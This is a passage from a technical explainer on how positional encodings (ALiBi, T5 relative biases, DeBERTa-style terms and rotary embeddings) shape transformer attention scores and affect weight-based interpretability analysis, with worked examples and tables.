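Before normalization, an attention weight is a content factor times a distance factor. For an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, the distance factor is 1 at the current token, 0.61 one token back and 0.007 ten tokens back. A key ten tokens back therefore needs a content score 5 points higher than the current token's to receive equal attention. With slope 1/256, it needs a score only 0.04 points higher at the same distance.

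| Slope | Factor 1 token back | 10 tokens back | 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1/4 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 1/32 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 1/64 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 1/128 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1/256 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Suppose the head from the "only dogs bark" example has slope 1/2. Its content scores for the query "bark" are still −1 for "only", 2 for "dogs" and 1 for "bark". In "only dogs bark", "dogs" now receives 61 percent of the attention. In "dogs only bark", it receives 48 percent, the same as "bark", because the penalty for two steps cancels the one-point advantage "dogs" has in content score.

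A head's positional kernel is its distance factor scaled to sum to 1 over the available keys. In GPT-2, Gibson could only approximate these kernels, partly because of layer normalization. Normalization does not affect $b(n)$, so the kernel can be computed directly from the table in T5 or the slope in ALiBi. The content part is also simpler to study, because a vocabulary table or an eigenvalue test on $W_{QK}$ needs only one calculation per head, whatever the distance between the tokens.

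### How the factors interact

The content and distance factors are no longer separate once the softmax divides their product by its total over all available keys, because the attention to one token then depends on the content and distance of all the others. In T5, it also depends on text length, because all distant tokens share a bucket and get the same bias. If a head's table adds 6 for the previous token and 0 for everything else, and all content scores are equal, the previous token receives 44 percent of the attention among 512 tokens but less than 3 percent among 15,000. ALiBi's distance factors shrink fast enough for their total to level off. With slope 1/2 and equal content scores, the current token receives 39 percent of the attention at either length.

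Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, measured this flattening in the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a T5 model trained to follow instructions. When the task was to find a topic in a long conversation, the largest weight in each attention pattern fell from an average of 0.28 at 512 tokens to 0.12 at 15,000. They divided all scores by a constant below 1, which raises both factors to the same power and sharpens the pattern. Accuracy at finding one line among 680 rose from 26 to 62 percent without further training.

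The length of the query vector also affects the balance between content and distance. If the query for "bark" were twice as long, its content scores would double to −2, 4 and 2, while $b(n)$ would stay the same. In "dogs only bark", "dogs" would then receive 73 percent of the attention instead of 48. A head can therefore depend mostly on content for tokens with long queries and mostly on distance for tokens with short ones, so the slope alone does not determine how far back it attends.

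### Patterns that a distance bias cannot produce

As in GPT-2's first layer, the score cannot favour a word at one distance only, but the softmax can partly make up for this. Suppose a learned table adds 10 at offset 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the content scores are 10 for "dogs", 15 for a special token at the start of the text and 0 for everything else. If "dogs" is the previous token, its total is 20 and it receives 99 percent of the attention. If "dogs" is further back, the start token receives almost 99 percent. The head therefore attends strongly to "dogs" only at offset 1, but this depends on the start token taking the attention when there is no match.

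Adding a distance bias to content scores doesn't let one head follow two rules that each match a different word at a different distance. For example, a head might need to attend to "dogs" one step back and "cats" two steps back, but not to "dogs" two steps back or "cats" one step back. If the words' content scores are $D$ and $C$, and $b(n)$ is the bias at $n$ steps back, the desired matches score $D + b(1)$ and $C + b(2)$, and the undesired ones score $D + b(2)$ and $C + b(1)$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the desired scores cannot both be higher than both undesired ones.

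ALiBi's bias is also always largest at the current token, which limits how much attention a head can give the previous token. In a long text with equal content scores, a head with slope 1/2 gives 39 percent of its attention to the current token, 24 percent to the previous one and 14 percent to the one before that. Even if the content scores ruled out the current token, the previous token would receive only 39 percent. Because all ALiBi slopes are below 1, that share has a ceiling of 63 percent in any head whose attention otherwise depends only on distance. A learned table has no such ceiling. Again with equal content scores, a table with a bias of 10 at offset 1 and 0 elsewhere gives the previous token 96 percent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens.

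### Separate matrices for content and position

Several schemes allow content and distance to interact by including some of the mixed terms from the GPT-2 expansion, with offsets instead of absolute positions. The first of these, by Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, has a learned vector $a_n$ for each offset and compares it with the query:

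$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + (W_Q x_i)^T a_n .$$

The distance bias now depends on the querying token. In a model where tokens can attend forwards, for example, the bias could favour distant tokens for a full stop and the next word for an adjective. Inkling's query-conditioned bias is similar.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, introduced a scheme with four terms, which *Highway Transformer* (2020) writes out. In the notation used here they are

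$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + (W_Q x_i)^T W_R\, r_n + u^T W_K x_j + v^T W_R\, r_n ,$$

where $r_n$ is a sinusoidal vector for the offset, $W_R$ is a separate matrix for positions, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors. The third term is a fixed preference for certain key tokens, regardless of where they are. The fourth depends only on the offset, so it is an additive relative bias like T5's.

DeBERTa is a Microsoft encoder model. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, motivate its design with the words "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more when they are adjacent than when they are in different sentences. Its score also has a term for the key's content and the offset:

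$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + (W_Q x_i)^T W_{K,r}\, r_n + (W_K x_j)^T W_{Q,r}\, r_{-n} .$$

Here the vectors $r_n$ are learned, and $W_{Q,r}$ and $W_{K,r}$ apply only to positions.

| Scheme | Content-content | Query content and offset | Key content and offset | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ALiBi | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transformer-XL | Yes | Yes | No (key content alone) | Yes |
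| DeBERTa | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

DeBERTa's is the only one of these schemes that can express the rule for "dogs" and "cats". In the other three rows, the score for a given query is still a number for the key plus a number for the offset, so the argument about equal sums applies. DeBERTa leaves out the offset-only term, which He et al. thought added little information, yet this is the only position term in T5 and ALiBi. DeBERTa can partly recover this term if all queries share a component, because the dot product of that component with $W_{K,r}\, r_n$ depends only on the offset. To find the recovered term, one has to separate the average query from the rest.

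The evidence on whether models need mixed terms is limited. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) compared encoders that use absolute position vectors. It found that giving words and positions separate matrices improved the models, and that removing the mixed terms made no difference. This fits the small effect of the mixed terms in GPT-2's first layer. However, these terms combine a word with an absolute position, such as "names" with "position 300", which is rarely useful in language. Mixed terms that combine a word with an offset can express more relevant information, such as which words form a phrase. On a synthetic task that requires both word identity and distance, *Deconstructing Positional Information* found that T5 and ALiBi biases performed worse than rotary embedding.

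These schemes keep a single $W_{QK}$ for all offsets, but they leave more to analyse than T5's bias does. In the first layer of a T5 model, each head has one distance curve. With the term from Shaw and colleagues, each head has one curve for every query token in the vocabulary, and DeBERTa adds a second set of curves for key tokens.

### Position in the content term of later layers

In the first layer, $x_i$ is a token embedding, so the first part of the score depends only on content. Later layers receive vectors that other heads have changed, and these can contain position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this is possible even in a causal transformer without positional encoding. With suitable weights, the first layer can write each token's absolute position into the residual stream, and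 later heads can turn it into scores of the form

$$f_{\text{content}} + f_{\text{distance}}(n) .$$

Nothing in ALiBi or in T5's decoder prevents this. If it happens, $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ contains a second distance term and the kernel calculated from $b(n)$ is incomplete. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that attention patterns in trained models without positional encoding were closer to those of T5-style models than to those of models with ALiBi, rotary or sinusoidal encoding. They did not test for hidden position terms in T5 or ALiBi models.

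Layers can also combine short-range information into longer-range information. Raffel and colleagues note that one T5 layer cannot distinguish offsets beyond 128, but later layers can. Shaw and colleagues' translation experiments support this. Without any position information, their model scored 12.5 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Distinguishing only earlier, current and later tokens raised the score to 25.5, and using exact offsets up to 16 gave 25.8. Shaw and colleagues suggest that several layers together may recover more precise positions.

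The effect of distance in a deep model can differ from the bias in any one head. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses the causal mask as a graph of which tokens can influence which. A distance penalty favours recent tokens within each layer, but over many layers the mask increases the influence of early tokens, because later tokens attend to them both directly and through intermediate tokens.

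Encoders have no causal mask, so they lack this source of position information. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, found that the token vectors of an encoder with only a T5-style bias retained little information about document structure, such as sentence boundaries. They also built an encoder with separate vectors for content and absolute position. Its attention scores were the sum of a content term, an absolute-position term and a T5-style bias. They removed each term in turn and measured the change in attention. Almost every head depended mainly on either content or absolute position, and the bias mattered only in the content heads. The absolute-position vectors came to represent sentences and paragraphs, perhaps because the bias already covered short distances.

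### Heads in trained models

Few published studies examine individual heads in trained T5, BLOOM or MPT models. BLOOM and MPT are open language models that use ALiBi. The main studies look at either the bias or the resulting attention, but not both for the same head.

The T5 tables contain shapes that ALiBi does not allow. In Flan-T5-XL's encoder, Chi and colleagues found one head whose bias favours nearby tokens and another whose bias suppresses them, leaving mostly distant tokens. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) trained a small model, with a separate table for every head in every layer, on SCAN, an artificial task in which commands such as "jump twice" become sequences of actions. They applied the softmax to each head's biases alone, which gives its positional kernel, and listed 14 of the 64 heads as dominated by particular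 offsets. The heads may not attend to those offsets on real inputs, because large content scores can override a kernel, as they do in head 1 of GPT-2.

ALiBi's slopes predict well how the share of zero attention weights in trained heads grows with distance. The exponential of a score below about −92 or −103, depending on the number format, is so small that computers round it to zero. Schröder and colleagues calculated that in a layer with 16 heads, 36.6 percent of the weights have reached zero by a distance of 2,048 tokens, assuming content scores of zero. When they ran BLOOM, MPT and a third ALiBi model, Falcon-RW, on web documents, the share of zero weights rose with distance much as predicted. The heads with steep slopes attend only to a sliding window of recent text.

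The rounding probably matters less than the exponential decline that causes it. In BLOOM's steepest head, the distance factor falls below one in a million after 20 tokens, long before it rounds to zero. The decline is much slower in models trained with $-m \log(n+1)$ instead of $-mn$. At slope 1/2, the factor ten tokens back is 0.30 instead of 0.007, and the weights still split into a content factor and a distance factor. Models with the logarithmic bias were much better at recalling a passphrase beyond the training length, scoring 0.77 out of 1 compared with 0.08, but worse at finding one hidden in a real document within the training length, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.68.

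In heads with the flattest slopes, content determines most of the attention pattern. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, classified the heads of four BLOOM models and found that 31 to 44 percent attend mostly to the first token, which has the largest distance penalty. According to the slope values in the paper, these are mainly the heads with the flattest slopes, although Schallon attributes the pattern to steep ones. With the flattest slope, the penalty at 100 tokens is only 0.39, so a small advantage in the content score can outweigh it.

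## Rotary embeddings and a query-key matrix that changes with distance

A T5 or ALiBi bias leaves each head with one query-key matrix for all distances. Rotary embedding rotates the queries and keys before the head compares them, so the matrix changes with distance. This affects most of the open language models that researchers might want to analyse.

### From two rotations to one

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) derived rotary embedding in *RoFormer* from the requirement that the score may depend on the two tokens and the offset between them, but not on the pair's position in the text. They began with two-dimensional queries and keys, which can be drawn as arrows in a plane. A simple solution is to keep each arrow's length fixed and let position change only its angle. Moving both tokens one place along the text must not change the angle between their arrows, so every step has to turn every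 arrow by the same amount. This amount is the rotary frequency, measured in radians per token.

A longer query consists of many such arrows, and pair $k$ has the frequency $\theta_k = \theta^{-2k/d}$, which runs from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001 for the usual $\theta = 10{,}000$. With $R_i$ as the rotation for position $i$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T\, R_i^T R_j\, W_K\, x_j .$$

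Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R_i^T$ turns pair $k$ back by $i\,\theta_k$ while $R_j$ turns it forward by $j\,\theta_k$. Together they turn it by $(j - i)\,\theta_k = -n\,\theta_k$. If $R(-n)$ is the matrix that does this to every pair, then

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W(n)\, x_j , \qquad W(n) = W_Q^T\, R(-n)\, W_K .$$

The matrix depends only on the offset between two positions, so it is the same for positions 3 and 2 as for positions 103 and 102. But the rotation sits between $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$, and folding it into either of them would give the right scores at only one offset. A rotary head therefore has a family of query-key matrices, one for each offset. The ordinary $W_{QK}$ is $W(0)$, which applies only when a token attends to itself.

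### A sum over frequencies

The matrices in this family have a lot in common. Turning a pair by any angle is a mixture of two fixed operations, leaving it alone and giving it a quarter turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos n\theta_k & \sin n\theta_k \\ -\sin n\theta_k & \cos n\theta_k \end{pmatrix} = \cos n\theta_k \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \sin n\theta_k \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

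Let $P_k$ be the matrix that keeps pair $k$ and sets all other coordinates to zero, and let $J_k$ give pair $k$ a quarter turn and set the others to zero. Then

$$W(n) = \sum_k \big( \cos(n\theta_k)\, A_k - \sin(n\theta_k)\, B_k \big), \qquad A_k = W_Q^T P_k W_K , \quad B_k = W_Q^T J_k W_K .$$

The matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ do not depend on the offset. Each has rank at most 2, because it involves only two of the head's coordinates. A head with $d$ coordinates has $d/2$ pairs, so it has at most $d$ of these fixed matrices. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a head with 128 coordinates uses 8,192 different matrices $W(n)$, but all of them are linear combinations of the same 128 matrices.

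At offset zero, every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so $W_{QK}$ is the sum of the $A_k$. The $B_k$, half of the set, do not appear in it, but they can have a large effect on the scores at other offsets.

For two given tokens, the expansion turns into a sum of waves:

$$s(n) = \sum_k r_k \cos(n\theta_k - \delta_k) .$$

Here $r_k$ is the product of the lengths of the query's and key's arrows in pair $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the angle by which the key's arrow leads the query's before any rotation. Each wave peaks at the offset where the rotation cancels this angle.

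Some models rotate only part of each head. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the score of such a head as two sums, one over the rotated pairs and one over the remaining coordinates. Position affects only the first sum. Gemma 4's global layers rotate a quarter of the pairs, and only those pairs make $W(n)$ differ from $W_{QK}$.

### The same words at different distances

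Suppose a head has a single pair, and the query and key are the same arrow of length 1. The score is then $\cos(n\theta_k)$:

| Frequency | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian per token | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 radians per token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score goes from positive to negative within two tokens at the higher frequency, but takes about 15,700 tokens to reach zero at the lower one.

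The head from the "only dogs bark" example also has just two coordinates. With a frequency of 1, its two fixed matrices are

$$A = W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the query "bark" gives these scores:

| Key token | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | −1 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
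| "dogs" | 2 | 1.08 | −0.83 | −1.98 |
| "bark" | 1 | 1.38 | 0.49 | −0.85 |

With rotation, "bark" gives "dogs" 31 percent of its attention in "only dogs bark", where "dogs" is one step back, and 10 percent in "dogs only bark", where it is two steps back. Without rotation, "dogs" receives 70.5 percent in both. The same rotary head links "bark" to "dogs" at one distance and directs attention away from "dogs" at another.

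"Only" does the opposite. Its score is −1 before rotation, but at two steps back it is the highest of the three. The key for "only" is 135 degrees ahead of the query for "bark", and rotating by one radian (57 degrees) per step closes most of that gap in two steps. In a rotary head, the effect of distance depends on which two tokens are involved, whereas an ALiBi head would have subtracted the same penalty from both words' scores at a given distance.

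### Do rotary scores fall with distance?

It is a common claim that rotary embedding makes attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. Su and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since distant words usually have less to do with each other. They proved a bound of the form

$$|s(n)| \le C \cdot D(n) ,$$

where $C$ depends on the query and key before rotation, and $D(n)$ depends only on the frequencies and the offset. They plotted $D(n)$ over 250 tokens and found that it tends to fall. But this is only a ceiling on the score, and a score can rise while the ceiling above it comes down.

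A head with eight coordinates shows both behaviours. With $\theta = 10{,}000$, its four pairs have frequencies of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. All arrows in the query have the same length, and a perfect match scores 1. The middle column below gives the scores for a key equal to the query. The right-hand column gives the scores for a key whose arrows start ahead of the query's by the angles that 100 tokens of rotation removes.

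| Offset | Key equal to the query | Key turned ahead by 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.17 |

When the key equals the query, the waves all peak at distance zero and go out of phase as the distance grows, so the score mostly falls, though unevenly. The other key's score is highest when it is 100 tokens before the query.

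*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves that one can construct such a key for any non-zero query and any offset. The peak is unique because no pair completes a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens. But the fastest pair makes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so a head that used only this pair would give offsets 100 and 144 almost the same score.

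They also proved that the expected score is zero at every offset if the coordinates of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Rotating such a key doesn't change its distribution, so the spread of the scores doesn't shrink with distance either. In simulations, they saw decay when every coordinate of the query and key was 1, but not when the vectors were random. They still saw no clear decay when they repeated one random query and one random key at every position, so the vectors have to be aligned with each other as well as constant. These results disprove the general claim, but they don't show what a typical head does, because queries and keys in trained models are not random.

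Rotary embeddings make some heads favour nearby tokens. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, considers a head that maps a token to the same vector as query and as key. Its score for a copy of the token $n$ positions earlier is a sum of terms $\cos(n\theta_k)$, each multiplied by the squared length of the vector's component in dimension pair $k$. The sum is largest at $n = 0$, so the head has a recency bias even if it uses only the slowest-rotating pairs.

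Some evidence also suggests that attention scores favour nearby tokens on average. In *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the mean score over many queries and keys. They examined the ratio between the cosine part of this mean and the curve for perfectly aligned vectors. If the ratio is positive and some further conditions hold, very close tokens score higher on average than very distant ones. In a trained model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio never fell below about 1.07 across 1,000 sampled pairs of positions up to 64,000 tokens apart.

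The theorem covers only extreme distances. With a $\theta$ of 500,000, the value they used in pretraining, it compares offsets of two or three tokens with offsets of more than 500,000. The measured ratio is more informative about ordinary texts, because it suggests that the average score contains a component shaped like the falling curve. Individual pairs of tokens can still depart from the average in either direction. A second theorem of theirs shows that in very long texts the average keeps returning to clearly positive and clearly negative values instead of settling at zero.

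Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, report that decay breaks down in texts longer than those seen in training. They suggest that too many query and key arrows are more than 90 degrees apart. Such a pair starts with a negative contribution, which rotation can raise, as it did for "only".

### Calculations that need a single matrix

Several tools for weight-based analysis begin with $W_{QK}$, and each of them now has a different result at every offset.

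The table of token pairs becomes

$$W_E^T\, W(n)\, W_E .$$

Each offset now has its own very large table. The expansion by frequency reduces these to $d$ fixed tables, but none of them gives a score by itself. To find out whether a head links "bark" to "dogs", one has to add up the waves and look at the score across offsets. A table calculated from $W_{QK}$ would list only the score at offset zero, which is 2 for this pair, although the two words can never be at that offset.

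Singular vectors have the same problem. A singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and researchers treat the pairs with the largest singular values as the ones that determine what the head attends to. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* reviews this work and notes that a naive treatment of rotary heads requires a separate matrix for each relative position. In the "bark" head, the largest singular value falls from 2.62 at offset 0 to 1.57 at offset 2. The directions also change. The leading pair raises the score between "bark" and "dogs" at offset 0 but lowers it at offset 2.

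Composition measures estimate how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. Let $W_{OV}$ be the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, which turns the vector of an attended token into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. As *formalizing composition* explains, researchers at Anthropic proposed dividing the size of a product of two matrices by the sizes of the two factors. For composition into the later head's keys, the measure is

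$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high value means that the directions the earlier head writes to are ones that the later head's keys depend on. The version for queries uses the transpose of $W_{QK}$. In a rotary model, $W(n)$ has to replace $W_{QK}$ in both, so the ratio becomes a function of the offset.

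An induction head has to match the earlier "Harry" whether it is ten tokens back or five hundred, and a high ratio at offset zero does not show that it can. The eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used for induction heads has the same limitation, because with rotary embeddings the product of matrices along the path contains $R(-n)$.

A calculation at offset zero is less accurate for some parts of a head than for others. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many rank-one pieces. They then calculated how strongly pieces of $W_Q$ interact with pieces of $W_K$ at each offset in the model's rotary attention. Some interactions changed with the offset and others did not. One matrix would have been enough for those that did not change, but identifying them required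 the calculation at many offsets.

### Value and output matrices

Standard rotary embedding does not change the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head moves. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, point out that two tokens with equal attention weights go through the same $W_{OV}$, however far each is from the query. In a one-layer model, we can therefore still calculate from the weights how attending to a token such as "keep" changes the next prediction, and a single table of these effects covers all distances. Measures of composition through the value matrices also remain valid.

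There are exceptions among recent designs. García-Castellanos and colleagues trained models that rotate the values along with the keys and undo the query position's rotation after the weighted average. Writing $W_V$ for the value matrix and $W_O$ for the output matrix, the information from a token at offset $n$ then passes through

$$W_O\, R(-n)\, W_V .$$

The output side of the head therefore also becomes a family of matrices. DeepSeek-V4 reportedly performs the same operation for a different reason. It stores keys and values in a shared compressed form, so rotating the keys also rotates the values, and the model applies a reverse rotation to correct for this.

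### Coordinate pairs as units

Rotary embedding makes individual parts of a query easier to interpret. In ordinary attention, the coordinates of a query are arbitrary, because any invertible change of basis leaves the scores alone. In rotary attention, the change has to do so at every offset. If $M$ multiplies $W_Q$ and $M'$ multiplies $W_K$, this requires

$$M^T R(-n)\, M' = R(-n) \quad \text{for all } n .$$

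At offset zero there is no rotation, so $M'$ must be the inverse transpose of $M$, as in ordinary attention. At other offsets, applying $M'$ before the rotation must give the same result as applying it afterwards. This rules out matrices that mix coordinate pairs rotating at different speeds, because the mixed coordinates would turn at the wrong speeds. It also rules out stretching a pair along one axis, because the rotation changes which part of the vector lies along that axis. Only rotation and uniform scaling within each pair remain. Scaling a key's pair up by some factor requires scaling the query's pair down by the same factor, and both must turn by the same angle.

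*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives this for the case where all frequencies differ. If two pairs had the same frequency, they could be mixed with each other. Coordinates that a partially rotary model leaves unrotated can also be mixed with each other in any way. For a fully rotated head with 128 coordinates, the freedom shrinks from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128, an angle and a scale for each of the 64 pairs.

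Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that if two rotary attention layers compute the same function, they differ only in the order of their heads, a rotation and scaling within each pair of query and key dimensions, and a change of basis between values and outputs. The proof assumes conditions that almost all possible weights satisfy. Adding sinusoidal vectors to the inputs instead still allows all the weight changes that leave the function of ordinary attention unchanged.

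This restriction made it easier for Tran and colleagues to align the queries and keys of two separately trained rotary heads, because they could solve a small problem with one unknown for each pair of dimensions. For ordinary heads, they had to search over all invertible matrices at once. The restriction was a disadvantage for *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates a model's internal vectors to remove extreme values, making the model easier to store with fewer bits. *GaugeQuant* uses the free rotation between values and outputs, but treats one angle per pair as too little to be worth using between queries and keys.

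Yao and colleagues point out that the length of a whole key and the cosine similarity between two keys are still not well defined, because one can rescale each pair of dimensions separately without changing the model's behaviour. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others. It could discard different keys under two sets of weights that produce identical scores. Yao and colleagues propose comparing two keys by how much the scores would change, on average over the model's actual queries, if one key replaced the other.

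Within a single pair, the product of the lengths of the query and key arrows, $r_k$, and the angle between the arrows, $\delta_k$, are the same in every equivalent set of weights. In the sum of waves, $r_k$ limits how much a frequency can contribute to a score, and $\delta_k$ determines the offsets at which it contributes most. We can therefore compare how much a head uses its fast and slow pairs, a comparison that would be meaningless for the coordinates of an ordinary query.

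## What the fast and slow rotary frequencies are used for

A rotary attention score is a sum of waves. The designer sets their frequencies $\theta_k$, and training determines their sizes $r_k$ and angles $\delta_k$. Trained models are commonly thought to use the fast pairs for position and the slow pairs for content. Measurements show that they tend to do this, but some slow pairs also respond to distance. If the split were strict, one fixed matrix would describe the content part of a head at every distance.

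### Wavelengths

The frequencies $\theta_k = \theta^{-2k/d}$ depend on the constant $\theta$, called the base. The wavelength of pair $k$, the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn, is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_k} = 2\pi\,\theta^{2k/d} .$$

For a head with 128 coordinates, this gives the following wavelengths in tokens:

| Pair $k$ | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
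| 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 24 | 199 | 862 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,440 |
| 40 | 1,990 | 22,900 |
| 48 | 6,280 | 118,000 |
| 56 | 19,900 | 609,000 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 2,560,000 |

Whether a pair counts as slow depends on the length of the text. Llama-2-7B has a base of 10,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, so 18 of its 64 pairs never complete a turn. Llama 3 8B has a base of 500,000 and was pretrained with a context of 8,192 tokens, so 29 of its pairs never complete one.

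### Which pairs have long arrows

Barbero and colleagues measured how Gemma 7B, an open Google model, uses its rotary frequencies. Each head has 128 pairs, and the base is 10,000. They ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotes, recorded the length of each pair's arrow in every query and key, and averaged the lengths over the 16 heads in each layer.

In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest arrows on average. Value vectors, which the model does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, and Gemma's pattern barely changed on Italian, Chinese, Python code or arithmetic. *RoSA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in the queries of Llama-2-7B, though its strength varied between layers.

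Within a head, most of the length falls in a few narrow groups of slow pairs, called high-norm bands. These begin at about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma and 0.0003 in Llama 3.1. (The paper gives 0.0001 for Llama, but its expression, $500{,}000^{-40/64}$, comes to 0.00027.) Llama's base is 50 times larger than Gemma's, yet its bands begin at only about half the frequency. Barbero and colleagues conclude that a larger base mainly gives a model more pairs that are slow enough to be useful.

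The fast pairs have long vectors mostly in the first and last layers. In Gemma's first layer, two of the 16 heads have especially long vectors in these pairs: one that makes each token attend to itself and a previous-token head. A head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 that attends to the current token also relies on fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues could reliably find heads that attend by position alone by looking for long vectors in the fastest pairs.

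The product of a pair's two arrow lengths, $r_k$, is the most the pair can add to a score or subtract from it. A pair with short arrows therefore can't affect the score much. A pair with long arrows might, but it adds nothing if the arrows are at right angles, and it doesn't change the attention pattern if it adds the same amount to every key.

Averages can hide a pair that matters in one head or for one rare token. Query lengths alone are also not well defined, since each pair can be rescaled. The Gemma plots avoid the rescaling problem because the same slow pairs are long in both queries and keys, so $r_k$ must be large too.

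### Content matches over long distances

The argument that slow pairs carry content rests on how slowly their contribution to the attention score changes as the tokens move apart. Suppose a query and a key point in the same direction in one pair, which adds 10 to their score at offset zero. In pair 56 at base 10,000, the match still adds 9.9 at an offset of 500 tokens and 9.5 at 1,000. In pair 0, it adds −8.8 at 500 tokens and −0.8 at 501. A head that has to find a name anywhere in the preceding page can use pair 56, but pair 0 would mostly add noise.

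An example from Gemma shows both kinds of pair in one head. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the special token at the start of the text. Fast pairs detect that the apostrophe is one step back, and a slow pair picks out the start token. In the slow pair, ordinary tokens all have roughly the same query, $(-4.1,\ 11.3)$, and the same key, $(11.2,\ -3.5)$. The start token's key is $(-2.5,\ 1.3)$. The dot products are

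$$(-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5, \qquad (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9 .$$

Gemma then divides scores by 16, the square root of the query vector's dimension, so these become −5.3 and 1.6. The start token's total score is about 2, so this pair contributes most of it. An apostrophe one token back scores about 7, which outweighs the start token's score.

This slow pair turns by only about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens, so the start token keeps its advantage throughout. It would lose that advantage in a longer text because, by the same arithmetic, the pair's contribution for an ordinary token becomes positive once that token is about 12,000 steps back.

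Theorem 6.1 in the paper by Barbero and colleagues generalizes this to any head with a single rotating pair. If the text is long enough, such a head cannot keep nearly all its attention on a target token at every possible position of the target. The proof relies on the fact that no pair completes a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens, so a pair eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle. One can therefore move the target to a position where its score is negative and, if necessary, move another token to a position where its score is positive. The target then no longer has the highest score, so it receives at most half of the attention. A head without rotation can keep its preference for a token at any distance.

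The theorem does not cover heads that combine several slow pairs, though Barbero and colleagues consider the simple case informative because a single frequency often dominates a band. It also does not specify how long the text has to be. With 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000, the slowest pair takes about 27,000 tokens to turn a perfect match into a perfect mismatch. With a base of 500,000, it takes 1.3 million. This difference gives a reason for the larger base in Llama 3.1, which has a context of 128,000 tokens. With a base of 10,000, even its slowest pair would make more than two full turns over that context.

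If slow pairs carry content and rotation only disturbs it, a model should do just as well without rotating them. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, some on English Wikipedia and others on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. They then compared the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

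| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
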